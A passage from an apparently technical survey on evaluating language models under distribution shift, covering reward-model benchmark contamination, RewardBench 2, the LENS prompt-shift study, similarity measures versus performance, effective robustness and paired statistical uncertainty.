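The correction removed 92% of the training prompts that matched benchmark prompts, but it reduced the number of benchmark prompts with a match by only a third. The dataset was described as decontaminated, yet it still contained matches for 15% of the benchmark.

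Scores rose slightly after the correction, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. The retraining also stopped early based on a validation set, which could account for part of the rise. A shared prompt helps a reward model less than it helps a model that has to answer, because the benchmark tests a choice between two particular answers. If the training pair contains other answers, or was judged by a different standard, the overlap may not help at all. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences at odds with RewardBench's. This would be labelling shift, but they didn't examine the pairs closely enough to confirm it.

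Even without leakage, which training data looks best can depend on the benchmark. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on different preference datasets. On RewardBench, a model trained on Magpie Air scored 87.8 and one trained on the Tülu 2.5 preference data scored 76.7. On another benchmark, RMB, the order reversed, with 62.5 for Magpie Air and 70.4 for Tülu.

### RewardBench 2 and downstream use

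*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unreleased requests from WildChat users, and the team checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty common benchmarks. In most of the test, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The new format explains much of the drop, because a model must now rank the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that ranks the right answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time would beat three wrong ones only 0.9³ = 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Real errors tend to occur together, so the format's effect is smaller than this. The prompts, the wrong answers and some of the skills tested are also new. Scores on the two benchmarks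 have a correlation of 0.97 among 17 models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, but they agree less closely for other developers' models, which is better evidence of adaptation to the old benchmark than the drop in scores.

RewardBench 2 scores are a good predictor of how a reward model performs in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per prompt, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven benchmarks, though including both weak and strong reward models tends to raise such correlations.

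RewardBench 2 scores predicted much less about the results of reinforcement learning. The team used each of the 17 reward models to train the same language model, whose average score started at 54.1. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 led to similar final performance, about level with a DPO model's 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did considerably worse. They were built on a different base model from the one being trained, or had learned only from Skywork pairs while the reinforcement learning used Tülu prompts. Malik and colleagues describe the second case as a mismatch in prompts, but Skywork's answers and labels differ from Tülu's too. The team advises developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own base model and data instead of using the finished model.

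### Why a fixed set of pairs ages

Reinforcement learning creates response shift even if the prompts never change. The language model moves towards answers that the reward model scores highly, and soon writes answers unlike those in the preference data. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible result under that penalty follows from rearranging the DPO formula:

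π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers contain a confident false claim, and the reward model scores these answers 2 points too high but treats all others alike. With β = 0.5, each flawed answer gets a weight of exp(4), or about 55, and flawed answers grow to 36% of the output. With β = 0.25, they reach 97%. A benchmark made from the starting model's answers would contain few pairs with a flawed answer, so the reward model could score very well on it and still cause the language model to make far more false claims.

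Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged, which limits the harm from reward model errors. If 1% of the language model's answers are flawed, the chance that a sample of 16 contains at least one flawed answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, so the reward model can select a flawed answer for at most about 15% of prompts. This may partly explain why benchmark scores predict best-of-N results better than training results.

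A benchmark also becomes outdated as newer language models replace the ones that wrote its answers, and as developers choose reward models by their scores on it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were already associated with worse results after reinforcement learning, less than a year after the benchmark's release. Liu, Zeng and colleagues reached 96.8 on RewardBench by filtering their data further, but did not release those models, partly because they couldn't tell whether the gain was real or due to overfitting.

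Developers can check whether a reward model has aged in this way by keeping the prompts fixed and collecting new answers from the language model at several points in its training. The original annotators, or a judge given the same instructions, then label pairs of these answers. If the reward model's accuracy falls from one checkpoint to the next while agreement between annotators holds steady, response shift is the likely cause. If agreement also falls, the answers have become harder to tell apart, which would lower the accuracy of even a sound reward model.

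## Whether measured distance predicts performance

A distance measure is useful for predicting performance if models do worse on data it places further away, and about equally badly on data at equal distances. The most direct test of this for instruction data is LENS (LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift), in which Seegmiller and Preum measured shift between groups of WildChat prompts. They found large performance losses under shift and concluded that the losses correlate with the measured distance, but their figures support the correlation much less strongly than the losses themselves.

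### The LENS experiment

Seegmiller and Preum took about 479,000 English prompts from WildChat, with the OpenAI models' replies, and divided them in three ways:

- By time, into twelve periods of equal size, which they call months. A model trains on prompts from the start up to some month M and answers prompts from a later month N.
- By user group, according to when a user first appeared (early, medium or late) and how many prompts the user sent per day (low, medium or high). IP addresses stand in for users. One of the nine combinations had too little data, which leaves eight groups.
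- By location, into five US states, Paris, Tokyo, Moscow and the Russian region of Krasnodar Krai.

Pairing a training set with a different test set gave 192 settings (64 for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for locations). The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each of the 27 distinct training sets, which made 81 models. Each training set had 10,000 prompts (5,000 for locations), for a total of about 225,000. The paper gives a total of 4.68 million training prompts because it counts a training set again for every setting that uses it.

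Each of these shifted models had a control trained on the same number of prompts, but from the test side. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie. The loss rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the control's answer. The table gives averages over the three base models.

| | Time | User group | Location | Random pairs |
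|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (lower means more shift) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Depth-based score (lower means more shift) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| BLEU (lower means more shift) | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity (higher means more shift) | 0.0100 | 0.0075 | 0.0186 | 0.0086 |
| Loss rate of the shifted model | 44% | 87% | 88% | – |
| Win rate of the shifted model | 37% | 2% | 1% | – |
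| Ties | 16% | 9% | 9% | – |

The results hardly depended on the base model. Across user groups, the loss rate was 85% for Llama, 88% for the smaller Qwen model and 89% for the larger one. Using a larger model therefore did not lower the loss rate, at least when the opponent was equally large.

The average loss rate over all settings is 73%, which the abstract presents as a large drop in performance. But two equally good models that tie on 16% of prompts will each lose about 42% of the comparisons, so the 44% loss rate for time periods is close to what no effect would produce. Leaving out ties, the shifted models won 45.5% of the comparisons between time periods, against an expected 50%. Between user groups they won only 2%, a much larger gap. However, the loss rate measures how often the control's answer was better, not how much better it was. The 87% loss rate between user groups could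 come from a judge who consistently notices a slight improvement or from one who sees good answers beside useless ones.

### Distance and loss in LENS

All four measures put the locations furthest apart, the time periods next and the user groups closest together. However, the loss rate for user groups is about twice the rate for time periods, despite their smaller measured shift (a MAUVE of 0.61 against 0.54).

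The same MAUVE score can accompany very different loss rates. The prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, far above the average for locations, and the models trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California prompts, against the usual 88% for locations. Within the location settings, then, the more similar pair had a lower loss rate, as it should if MAUVE is a useful measure. But 0.54 is also the average MAUVE for time periods, where the loss rate was 44%, so the score alone could not have shown which loss rate to expect.

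Seegmiller and Preum base their conclusion mainly on the time settings, where MAUVE falls and the loss rate rises as the gap between training and test months grows. They call this a correlation but give no coefficient. The loss rates also vary little across the 64 time settings, with a standard deviation of about 5 points for each base model. A loss rate of 44% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of √(0.44 × 0.56/100), which is also about 5 points, so most of the spread could be sampling noise. Averaging the settings with the same gap can still reveal a trend, but probably one of only a few points.

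A trend over time can also have other causes. The replies in WildChat came from various OpenAI models. If the later models were better, a control trained on later months would have learned from better answers as well as more familiar prompts. Its advantage would then grow with the gap even if the prompts stayed the same.

Across user groups, MAUVE varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.2, but each base model's loss rate varied by only 2 to 4 points, so groups at very different distances had almost the same loss rate.

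### Possible causes of the mismatch

The paper does not discuss why performance drops so much more for user groups than for time periods. The explanations that follow are inferences from its design, and the study did not test them.

The controls are not equally strong. A control for a user group trains entirely on prompts from that group. A control for month N trains on a random sample from all the months up to N, and with equal months numbered from 0 this means that

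share from the test month = 1/(N + 1)

share from months the shifted model also trained on = (M + 1)/(N + 1)

In one of the paper's examples, a model trained on months 0 to 3 loses 53% of its comparisons on month 7. Half of the control model's training prompts also come from months 0 to 3, and only an eighth come from month 7. Two models with such similar training should perform similarly, whatever the distance between the training data and the test. MAUVE compares the shifted model's training prompts with the test prompts, so it doesn't measure the overlap between the two models' training data. This overlap alone could explain a good part of the gap between 44% and 87%.

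Another possible cause is that the control models trained on other prompts by the test users. Seegmiller and Preum kept the test prompts out of the control's training data, but they don't describe separating the data by user. In the user-group and location splits, one person's prompts can therefore appear in both the control's training data and the test, while the shifted model has trained on none of that person's prompts. In the time splits, both models may have trained on earlier prompts by the same people. The control's advantage in the user-group and location splits would explain why their loss rates are nearly identical despite such different MAUVE scores.

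The researchers' examples make this plausible. When they read 90 pairs of prompts by hand, they found several variations of one heavy user group's template, which asks for a very short message to send in a discussion. Removing exact repeats leaves prompts that fill in the same template differently, so the control may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. The examples from Pennsylvania include two requests for scripts about college sport, which could easily reflect one person's hobby rather than a regional trait.

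Templates are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If they were, the loss rate should be clearly lower when light users supply the test, because they wrote more varied prompts with fewer patterns. A standard deviation of 2 to 4 points over all 56 settings leaves little room for such a difference.

The language filter also let some French through. One prompt from the supposedly English Paris data begins "explique de manière claire", so part of the measured shift for Paris, and part of the loss, may be a change of language. This can't explain the general result, because Paris is one of the two locations in only 16 of the 72 location settings. Even if the shifted models had lost every comparison in those 16, the average loss rate in the other 56 would still be about 85%.

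Win rates of 1% and 2% are so low that the evaluation needs checking, because both models in each comparison start from the same base model and train on the same number of WildChat prompts. A generally better training set can't explain the result. Models trained on it would also win on other groups' prompts, but in LENS nearly every model wins on its own group's prompts and loses on those of other groups. Strong specialisation could produce that pattern, and so could a mistake in generating the answers or recording which model wrote them. It is less likely that the judge favoured whichever answer came first, since that should have distorted the time settings as well.

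| Possible cause | Control that would decide | Result if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| Time controls share training months with the shifted models | Train the time controls on prompts from month N alone | The loss rate for time rises well above 44% |
| Later replies came from better models | Have one model write new replies to all the prompts | The trend over time weakens |
| Controls trained on the test users' other prompts | Keep all of a user's prompts on one side, and limit the number per user | The loss rates for user groups and locations fall |
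| Heavy users repeat templates | Remove near-copies of test prompts from the control's data | The loss rate falls mainly where heavy users supply the test |
| The Paris data contain French | Check the language of every prompt | Only the Paris settings change much |
| The evaluation has a fault | Compare two models trained on separate random samples of one group, in both answer orders | One model wins far more often, although both should win equally |

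Most of these controls would take little work. Each month has about 40,000 prompts, enough for both a training set of 10,000 and a test set. The comparison in the last row would also provide the random-split baseline for the loss rate, which is missing from the first table.

### Comparing many tasks or many datasets

An older study tested the same idea on pretraining data. Yauney and colleagues began with a task whose difficulty they could hold constant. They had Pythia 6.9B, an open model pretrained mostly on English text, tell whether a post came from a forum on bicycles or one on theoretical computer science. In this experiment, accuracy was highest on the English posts and fell as distance increased across the series of partial translations described earlier.

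The relationship disappeared in comparisons between different tasks. Six similarity measures were correlated with scores on BIG-bench Lite, a collection of varied reasoning and knowledge tasks, for three models with and without worked examples. None of the 30 correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests. For Pythia, the correlation between MAUVE and the scores was −0.36, although the hypothesis predicts a positive one. These results are weaker evidence against a relationship than they seem, because there were so few tasks that even a correlation of −0.67 was not significant. That correlation was between word-pair overlap and the scores of Flan-T5, the only instruction-tuned model of the three, and it had the sign expected for that measure.

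Similarity did not identify the easier items within a task either. For example, a T5 model fine-tuned on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was no more accurate on test items that were closer to its fine-tuning data. Yauney and colleagues also show why text similarity alone can't predict performance. When they kept the same forum posts but asked whether the author had posted before or after noon, similarity to the pretraining data barely changed, but accuracy fell to chance.

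Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, tested whether similarity between instruction data and benchmarks predicts performance. They trained more than 1,000 models, mostly by fine-tuning twelve base models on ten datasets with 1,000 examples from each, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings. Its correlation with the average gain in score was 0.11, which was not significant.

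Broad topic still mattered. The mathematics datasets helped most on the two mathematics benchmarks, and one of the code datasets improved coding scores. A single correlation over all pairs can hide this, because some benchmarks leave far more room for improvement than others. Correlating similarity with gains separately for each benchmark would have been a fairer test.

Training on data close to a benchmark may not improve performance on it. Training on FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, lowered most scores even though its knowledge subset contains questions from BoolQ and Natural Questions, two of the twelve benchmarks. Harada and colleagues name only Natural Questions as an exception. Response shift may explain the lower scores, since items in the knowledge subset average 22 words, compared with nearly 400 in the chat dataset UltraChat, but the study did not test this.

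Perplexity predicted gains better. Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model, before any fine-tuning, led to larger improvements for many models and benchmarks. The benchmark plays no part in calculating this perplexity, so the result is not evidence that distance from the benchmark matters. LENS instead measures the fine-tuned model's perplexity on the test prompts. The measure used by Harada and colleagues can help a developer choose among training sets for a given base model, but it cannot show which benchmarks lie far from the chosen set. It may also partly measure answer quality, if clean and conventional answers have low perplexity under the base model.

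They also found that a dataset's effects depend a good deal on the model. Two datasets could have similar effects on one base model and conflicting effects on another. A distance computed from the texts alone cannot reflect this, since it is the same for every model.

### Gradient similarity

A gradient brings the model into the comparison. It describes how training on an item would change the model, so two items count as similar if they would change it in the same way. The calculation needs a training item z and a benchmark-like example q, both with answers:

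1. Compute the model's loss on the answer to q.
2. Find the gradient g_q, a vector with one number for each trainable parameter. Each number shows how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased.
3. Compute the gradient g_z for the training item in the same way.
4. Consider one small training step on z. It moves the parameters by −η·g_z, where η is the step size, and changes the loss on q by approximately −η(g_q · g_z).
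5. Take the cosine similarity of g_q and g_z, just as for two embeddings.

Take a toy model with two parameters, a step size of 0.01 and a benchmark example with the gradient (3, 4):

| Gradient of the training item | Dot product | Cosine | Change in loss on the benchmark example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −25 | −1 | +0.25 |

Training on the first item improves performance on the benchmark example, training on the middle one has no effect, and training on the last one lowers performance. Ordinary text embeddings can't show that an item is harmful, because a low cosine between two embeddings only means that the texts differ.

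A real model has billions of parameters, so storing full gradients for every training item is impractical. LESS, a selection method from 2024, computes gradients only for a small set of added LoRA weights and compresses them by random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between vectors. For training items, it replaces the plain gradient with the update that Adam, the usual optimiser, would make. It also averages the similarity over several checkpoints, because an item that helps early in training may not help later.

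Unlike an embedding of the prompts, a gradient depends on the answers, so it can reflect response shift. Using gradients requires answers for the benchmark-like examples and a forward and backward pass through the model for every training item.

Embedding similarity and gradient similarity can differ widely. *GRADIENTSPACE* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) took 500 pairs of texts from a semantic similarity benchmark and found that the cosine similarity of a pair's embeddings was a poor predictor of the cosine similarity of its gradients in Llama 2 7B. These texts were not instructions with answers, so the match might be better on real training data. A further experiment suggests that embeddings do hold some of the relevant information. *GRADIENTSPACE* split a mixture of finance, stories, code and mathematics into groups and trained a separate set of LoRA weights on each. Accuracy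 with Llama 2 was 38.3% for random groups, 53.3% for groups based on embeddings and 59.1% for groups based on gradients, compared with 48.1% for a single set of weights trained on everything. Grouping by embeddings therefore brought nearly half the improvement that grouping by gradients did.

### Which distances track loss and scores

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) compared three representations as predictors of performance: LESS gradients, the internal activations of the model being fine-tuned, and embeddings from a separate sentence-embedding model. For each of five benchmarks, they used each representation to rank a large pool of instruction data by its distance from a small set of example items, called the query set. They then divided the pool into ten bands, from nearest to furthest, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 500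 examples from each band.

With gradient representations, the loss on the query set rose steadily from the nearest band to the furthest for all five benchmarks. The other two representations showed little consistent pattern, and each had one case in which the furthest band gave the lowest loss.

The result for gradients follows partly from the method, because gradient similarity estimates how much a training item will lower the loss, and the researchers measured the loss on the same query examples they had used to compute the distances. Scores on the separate test items are a harder check, and gradient distance still correlated strongly with them in the expected direction for four of the five benchmarks. This is the best evidence from any of these studies that a distance can rank training sets by performance.

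Selecting by gradient distance did not yield the best training data, however. On four of the five benchmarks, training on the nearest band by sentence embeddings gave a higher score than training on the nearest band by gradients, despite a much higher loss on the query set. The correlation also weakened with newer base models and with a different pool of instruction data, Dolci Instruct. With that pool, gradient distance was still linked to loss, but selection by activations or embeddings matched or beat selection by gradients on test scores. With larger training sets, random samples often did as well as selected ones, and for some combinations of model and benchmark even the strongest selection methods did not improve on the untuned model.

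Nayak and colleagues also show that the method of choosing training items matters even when the representation stays the same. One method, which picks the items with the highest similarity to any query example, did poorly on three of the five benchmarks. It can fill most of the training set with items that resemble the same few queries. Another method, which cycles through the query examples and adds the nearest remaining item for each, tended to do best with small training sets. Only this second method guarantees that every query example gets some similar training items.

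### Experiments that change the training data

When researchers correlate distance with performance across tasks, they don't control for the other differences between those tasks. They can avoid this problem by keeping the test fixed and varying how much similar material the training data contains.

He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, varied the order of the training data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on up to 20 items from each of 1,600 tasks in the Flan-mini collection and tracked its loss on 225 other tasks. Loss fell fastest when the items most similar to the test data came first, slowest when they came last, and at a rate in between when the order was random.

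In a larger experiment, one training set contained only the most dissimilar items from a pool of over a million. Another began with the same kind of items but continued with similar ones. The two loss curves stayed close for about 950 steps, until the model with the mixed set reached the similar items and its loss fell further. This is much better evidence of an effect than a correlation between finished datasets, because the two runs diverged just when their data did.

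It is less clear whether this was an effect on ability. The researchers measured only loss in these comparisons, and they acknowledge that they made only a few runs with one model. They also split the tasks at random, and the collection combines several sources of templated tasks, so the nearest training items may include other versions of test items. Training on these could teach the model the expected answer format or even the answers. He and colleagues cite the study by Yauney and colleagues to support the idea that similar data improves performance, but only that study's translation experiment clearly supports this.

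Strong experimental evidence shows that pretraining on benchmark-like data raises benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, introduced a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). BETR embeds 10 million web documents together with the training examples of ten benchmarks. For each benchmark example, it ranks the documents by similarity, and it scores each document by its best rank across all the examples. It then trains a small classifier to recognise the top tenth, uses the classifier to score the whole collection, and keeps only the highest-scoring 10% for training.

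The researchers trained over 500 models on different data and with different amounts of compute. BETR needed a little under half as much compute as a strong existing filter to reach the same accuracy, and about a fifth as much as unfiltered data. It improved results on nine of the ten benchmarks. The selected documents were not close copies of benchmark items, since even the top-ranked ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to their nearest example. The researchers removed n-gram matches with the test items, but reworded duplicates may remain.

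Models trained on documents selected for their similarity to 39 other benchmarks did as well as or better than models trained with the existing filter on the original ten. Part of the benefit therefore comes from text that is useful for many tests, not only from closeness to a particular benchmark. Models trained on data chosen for the ten benchmarks scored highest on those ten but lost some of their broader abilities.

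The benefit of close matching also shrank with scale. Small training runs did best with the top 3% of the data, while runs a thousand times larger did best with about 30%. Results from a small model may therefore overstate how strongly distance is related to performance in a large one.

Fine-tuning on similar items does not always help. Benchmark scores did not improve when Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the nearest items that were not duplicates. The equivalent of BETR for instruction data would train models with 0%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the prompts replaced by benchmark-like ones, keep training set size and answer source fixed, and score each model on the target benchmark and a control benchmark. A steady rise on both would suggest a general gain, while a rise on the target benchmark alone would suggest that the model had only practiced that benchmark's particular form.

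### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because Yauney and colleagues compared the difficulty of different tasks with the pretraining data held fixed, while the BETR experiments compared different training data on the same tasks. Both results can be true. For example, more legal text in the training data may improve a model's score on a bar exam, even if that exam remains harder than a film quiz that barely resembles the training data.

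The range of distances in a study also affects the correlation. If distance and score have a correlation of −0.6 over a broad collection of datasets, a study that covers only a third of that spread of distances, with the same scatter around the trend, will find a correlation of about −0.24. With a few dozen datasets, that may well not be significant. Yauney and colleagues suggest that all their tasks may have been too close to the pretraining data for differences in similarity to matter. Their translated texts covered a much wider range, which may be why the effect appeared there.

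Distances between prompts also miss differences in answer quality, because they don't take the responses into account. They can miss differences in difficulty too. The logic puzzles resembled ZebraLogic but were much easier, and training on them lowered the score. Ready-made datasets can differ in distance, answer quality and difficulty all at once, so a study that compares them can miss a real effect of distance.

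Distance from the instruction data matters less when the base model already learned the relevant ability in pretraining. If a model can solve most of a benchmark without fine-tuning, training on either near or distant examples will improve its score little. This may be why Nayak and colleagues found less consistent trends in test scores with newer models, which had trained on far more text.

Whether distance predicts performance also depends on whether researchers measure loss or accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.30 and a wrong option 0.50. After training on similar items, the probability of the right option rises to 0.45 and that of the wrong one stays at 0.50. The loss on the correct answer has fallen from 1.20 to 0.80, but the model still chooses the wrong option, so its accuracy is unchanged. Loss can also fall because the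 model has learned to phrase its answers like the reference answers. The findings of He and colleagues and the most consistent results for gradient distances concern loss, so they are weaker evidence about benchmark scores than about how well a model predicts the reference answers.

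## Testing a claim that a model is robust to the shift

The distance between the training data and a benchmark does not by itself show how much a model's score will drop, so a claim of robustness needs a test of the model itself. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on everyday requests for spreadsheet formulas, which a program checks by running them, and then claims that the model is robust to accountants' requests. This could mean that the model scores as well on accountants' requests as on everyday ones, that its score drops less than other models' scores do, or that the new training data made the drop smaller. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another, since a model whose score drops by 22 points can still have a smaller drop than the other models.

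The team also has to say which kind of shift it means. Accountants may write longer prompts about different tasks, which is prompt shift. Their benchmark may also count working formulas as wrong because they are hard to audit, even though the prompts don't ask for formulas that are easy to audit. That would be labelling shift, so a low score would not show poor robustness.

The next step is to measure the shift on the same prompts the team will use for scoring, and to report the random-split baseline with it. If several good classifiers can barely distinguish the two sets of requests, a stable score is weak evidence of robustness, because there was hardly any shift.

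A single shifted test set can show that the score drops, but not which part of the shift caused the drop. Graded test sets introduce the shift in steps. The team could start from everyday requests, make them longer, then add constraints, then switch to accounting topics, and score the model after each step. If the score falls at only one step, the change made at that step is the likely cause. Mixing accountants' requests into the everyday ones in growing proportions works for calibrating a distance measure, but it doesn't help here because the score on a half-and-half mixture is the average of the two scores.

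### What to compare the score with

| Comparator | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The base model, before fine-tuning | What the fine-tuning added or removed |
| A matched-training control | How much of the drop comes from unfamiliar data and how much from harder items |
| A control benchmark | Whether a gain extends beyond one benchmark |
| Other models trained on the same data | Whether the model loses less than its unshifted score would predict |

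The matched-training control often changes the conclusion most. Suppose the model scores 80% on everyday requests and 58% on accountants' requests, while a control trained on accountants' requests scores 61% on them. Then only 3 points of the 22-point drop come from the model's lack of training on accountants' requests, and the rest probably comes from those requests being harder. The IFBench results described earlier lack such a control. The control's training data also needs checking, since the LENS controls, for example, may have trained on other prompts by the people who supplied the test.

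A control benchmark has to test the same ability, and the model has to score well above chance on it, as with HumanEval in the experiments on duplicates.

### Effective robustness

Models that score higher on an unshifted test usually score higher on a shifted one too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports strong correlations between the two scores in image classification, across many kinds of model, training set sizes and training lengths. A higher score on a shifted test may therefore show only that a model has improved in general.

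Looking at the drop instead doesn't solve the problem. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score under shift and also the larger drop, so the two criteria disagree about which is more robust. The paper's solution is to compare each model with the shifted score that other models with the same unshifted score tend to reach:

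effective robustness = shifted score − β(unshifted score)

The function β is the baseline, a curve fitted to the scores of ordinary models. Suppose that for spreadsheet models it is

shifted score = 0.9 × unshifted score − 13

The team's old model scored 70 on everyday requests and 50 on accountants' requests, exactly on the line. The new model scores 80 and 58. The line predicts 0.9 × 80 − 13 = 59 on accountants' requests, so the new model is 1 point below the prediction. It handles accountants' requests better than the old model did, but no better than expected from its improvement on everyday requests.

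*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* uses the term "relative robustness" for the direct effect of a change on the shifted score. Here that effect is +8 points. Both relative and effective robustness are needed, because effective robustness can rise while a model gets worse. If a model's scores fell to 40 on everyday requests and 30 on accountants' requests, its score on accountants' requests would still be 7 points above the predicted 23.

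This straight line can't be right everywhere, because it predicts a negative score for any model below about 14%. Researchers usually avoid this problem by fitting the line after converting each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a) − ln(1 − a), as *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes. The choice matters for small effects. A logit line through the old model's scores with a slope of 0.6 would predict 58.0 for the new model, and the 1-point shortfall would disappear.

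For language models, the harder problem is finding the other models. The image classifiers in this research had all trained on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, so "unshifted" meant the same for each. Language models rarely share their instruction data, so a test that is unshifted for one may be shifted for another. The team would have to make its own reference models by fine-tuning base models of several sizes on the everyday requests. Fine-tuning on random subsets of those requests could supply more points with little compute. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that, for the image shifts it considers, changing only the size of the training set changes accuracy but not effective robustness. The team would need to check whether this also holds for instruction data.

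The line may also fit badly. Miller, Taori and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial image corruptions and for a dataset of tissue samples. If the reference models scatter by 5 points around the line, a model 3 points above it is unremarkable.

### Changed mix or lower accuracy

A model's score may drop partly because the test contains more of the kinds of requests the model already handled poorly. Suppose 80% of everyday requests are easy and the model solves 90% of them, while the other 20% are hard and it solves 50%. Among accountants' requests, 40% are easy and it solves 85% of them, while the other 60% are hard and it solves 45%.

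everyday score = 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82

accountants' score = 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 45 = 61

To split the 21-point drop, keep the old accuracies and change only the mix. That gives 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66, so the changed mix accounts for 16 points. The remaining 5 points are lower accuracy within the categories. With p and q as a category's shares before and after the shift, and a and a′ as its accuracies, the general formula is

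drop = Σ (p − q)·a + Σ q·(a − a′)

Any model that scores lower on hard requests would lose points when their share triples, so the 16 points don't measure how well the model carries its abilities over to new requests. The 5 points could come from a failure to carry those abilities over, or from accountants' "easy" requests being a little harder than everyday ones.

Changing the accuracies before the mix gives the same split in this example, but only because accuracy fell by 5 points in both categories. If accuracy had stayed at 90% on easy requests and fallen to 40% on hard ones, the total drop would be 22 points. The mix would account for 16 of those points if it changed first and 20 if the accuracies changed first. Reporting both results, or their average, prevents anyone from choosing the more flattering one.

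The categories must not be based on the tested model's errors. If the team labels every item its model got wrong as "hard", the mix will automatically account for the whole drop. Finer categories can also move points from the second part of the formula to the first, so the team should choose the categories before it sees the scores.

### Fixing the analysis and reporting uncertainty

The choice of grading program can also decide the result. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, the base version of Qwen3 14B beat the instruction-tuned version on MATH-500 by 10.8 points with one grader and by 0.8 with another. The same paper tests instruction-tuned models on Math-Perturb Hard, a set of MATH problems altered so that the familiar method no longer works. The tuned Qwen model scores 38 points lower on Math-Perturb Hard than on MATH-500 with the first grader,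 and 16 points lower with the second.

Writing down the grader, prompts, test sets, comparators, main measure and rule for picking the checkpoint before seeing any results prevents researchers from adjusting these choices to suit the results. The checkpoint, the saved version of the model that counts as final, should be the one that does best on unshifted validation data. The number of comparisons also needs to be fixed in advance. With ten independent shifted test sets and no real effect, the chance that at least one difference passes the usual 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

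When two models answer the same items, most items tell us nothing about the difference, because both models get them right or both get them wrong. Only the changes count. Suppose the accountants' benchmark has 500 requests, and the new model solves 90 that the old one failed but fails 50 that the old one solved. The gain is 40 requests, or 8 points. With b newly right, c newly wrong and n items in total, the paired standard error is

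SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(140 − 3.2) / 500 = 0.023

or 2.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 13 points. Treating the scores of 50% and 58% as if they came from separate sets of requests would give a standard error of 3.1 points.

If the everyday test also has 500 items, sampling error in the new model's two scores gives the 1-point shortfall in effective robustness a standard error of about 2.7 points, not counting any uncertainty in the line. The team can therefore say that the model improved on accountants' requests, but not whether it is more or less robust than expected.

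These formulas assume that items are independent. If the 500 requests come from 50 templates with ten versions each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1.7. The 8-point gain is then only about two standard errors from zero. The formulas also leave out variation between training runs, which can be larger than the error from sampling items. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the same model, fine-tuned three times on 128 examples, averaged 82% on a shifted test set, with a spread of ±25 points. Testing a claim about a training method therefore requires several training runs, unlike testing a claim about one finished model.

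### Equal practice before the test

A model can look robust to a shift because its earlier training included the test's type of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It doesn't require leaked test items, and they don't consider it cheating. Developers do it when they add instruction data to pretraining or choose pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores.

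The researchers compared 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention such practices, and estimated the gap in scores between the groups at equal pretraining compute. To remove differences in these practices, they fine-tuned every model on the same data and measured the gap again. The data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

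| Advantage of one group, in points | Before equal training | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer over older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models given extra practice over the same models without it, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models given extra practice over the same models without it, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The last two rows come from a check on the method. The researchers trained some older models on the task, which gave them an advantage much like that of the newer models. They then removed this advantage by training all the models equally.

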